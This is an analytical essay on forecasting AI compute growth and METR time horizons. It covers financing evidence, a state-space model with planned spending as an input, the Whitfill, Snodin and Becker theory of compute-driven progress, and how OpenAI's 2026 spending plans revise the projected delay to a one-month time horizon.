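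Evidence on whether financing will limit compute growth is mixed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an Anthropic expansion announced when the company's annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Google and the chip company Broadcom guaranteed much of the debt. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that compute per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy.

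### Planned spending as a known input

A state-space model can include a variable whose future values the forecaster supplies:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \gamma x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \hat y_{T+h} = \ell_T + h\,\hat b_T + \gamma x_{T+h}$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of compute and $x_t$ is the logarithm of spending, using actual spending for the past and planned spending for the future. The trend $\mu_t$ covers everything else, such as cheaper chips. The Kalman filter can estimate $\gamma$ along with the level and slope by treating $\gamma$ as an unobserved quantity that never changes.

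Spending has grown almost as steadily as compute, so past data cannot separate $\gamma$ from the slope. Suppose compute has grown by 2 doublings (4×) a year and spending by 1.6 (3×). With $\gamma = 1$, spending explains 1.6 of compute's 2 doublings and the trend explains the other 0.4. With $\gamma = 0$, the trend explains all 2. Both versions fit the past equally well at every forecast distance. If planned spending then grows by only 1.5× a year, the model with $\gamma = 1$ forecasts 1 doubling of compute a year, while the model with $\gamma = 0$ still forecasts 2. After four years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 16.

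$\gamma$ therefore has to come from outside the series. For compute, $\gamma = 1$ by an accounting identity, because compute is dollars multiplied by operations per dollar.

The standard formulas treat the planned value $x_{T+h}$ as certain, but plans can be wrong, so a forecaster should add $\gamma^2$ times the variance of the plan's error to the forecast variance. A rolling-origin test also has to use the plan as it stood at each forecast origin.

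### Deriving time horizons from compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use planned compute to forecast METR's time horizon, and they derive the missing coefficient from a theory. It starts with two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ measures how much algorithmic improvements multiply the effect of $C$. $E$ is the compute developers use for experiments. The second equation is a standard economic model of research, in which ideas come from experiments and may get harder to find as $A$ rises.

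Let $g$ denote a growth rate, and let $\eta$ be the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. The first equation gives $g_Y = \eta(g_C + g_A)$. Dividing the second by $A$ shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. If experimental compute grows steadily, $g_A$ settles at the rate that keeps this product constant, which is $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of total research compute $R$, then

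$$g_Y = \eta\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so $\eta$ must have been constant as well. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. In the trend model, the time horizon's slope then has no random changes of its own and varies only with the known input.

To test whether $\eta$ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log time horizon within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for inefficient mixes of data and model size. But most of these time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for this flattening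 lengthens the predicted delays from a compute slowdown.

The most contestable assumption is that compute alone limits research. It rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more compute. In a version of the model that adds human researchers, halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%. This result changes if AI systems can do the researchers' work. In that version, with compute growing 4× a year, doubling the growth rate of time horizons would require research labour to grow about 45-fold a year. Hiring could not achieve this, since OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6× a year, but AI agents might.

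It is also doubtful that the training run for a developer's flagship model takes a fixed share of its research compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the training run for its flagship model shrank.

### Four years' delay

To project compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that operations per dollar would improve at the past rate. Compute growth stays close to trend until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030 they hold it at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, a one-month time horizon at 50% success is delayed from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because AI systems reach that milestone later and make more of the progress toward it at the slower rate.

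The choice between slopes moves the same milestone by about two years. From a time horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025, doubling every seven months reaches one month of work in autumn 2029, and doubling every four months reaches it in autumn 2027. This gap is roughly the difference between a stiff trend model and a responsive one, so the fitting rule is unlikely to move the date by more. The larger, four-year shift comes from one assumption about 2028 that could not have come from fitting the 2025 data.

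### The projection in late 2026

OpenAI's plans have grown since. In February 2026, it gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, wrote in July that the figure would reportedly rise to $750 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July company presentation with a total of $856 billion, though this may also count infrastructure that the February figure left out.

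Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026, triple its 2025 spending. If each total covers 2026 to 2030 and spending grows by a constant factor each year, the plans imply the rates below. The rates use Epoch AI's figure of 1.49× a year for the improvement in compute per dollar. The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' observation that OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate.

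| Planned total to 2030 | Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Implied doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45× | 2.2× | 11 months |
| $750 billion | 1.57× | 2.3× | 10 months |
| $856 billion | 1.64× | 2.4× | 9 months |

Even the largest plan implies a slowdown from the past doubling time of seven months. If these rates applied from the start of 2027, they would delay the one-month milestone by 10 to 17 months, not four years. Spending that rises quickly and then flattens would bring a later but sharper slowdown, closer to the one in the original projection. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts, got $614 billion by 2030, and warned that delays and cancellations could reduce that total. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving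 users, so research compute could grow more slowly than any of these totals.

Time horizons have exceeded the projection. Starting from METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November 2026, they would reach one month of work by mid-2028 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Reaching it only in 2033 would require the doubling time to lengthen immediately to about two and a half years. If the new tasks overstate the time horizon by a factor of 2.3, it would still reach one month in early 2029 at the old pace.

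Anthropic's recent progress, which METR judged to be about twice as fast as before, is harder to reconcile with the theory. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI help with research and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Faster growth in experimental compute could still explain part of it, because the theory counts both kinds of compute. But if METR is right about AI's contribution, the ratio of the rate of progress to the growth rate of compute has risen, and a forecast that holds this ratio at its 2019–2025 value will be too slow even if the compute plan is exactly right.
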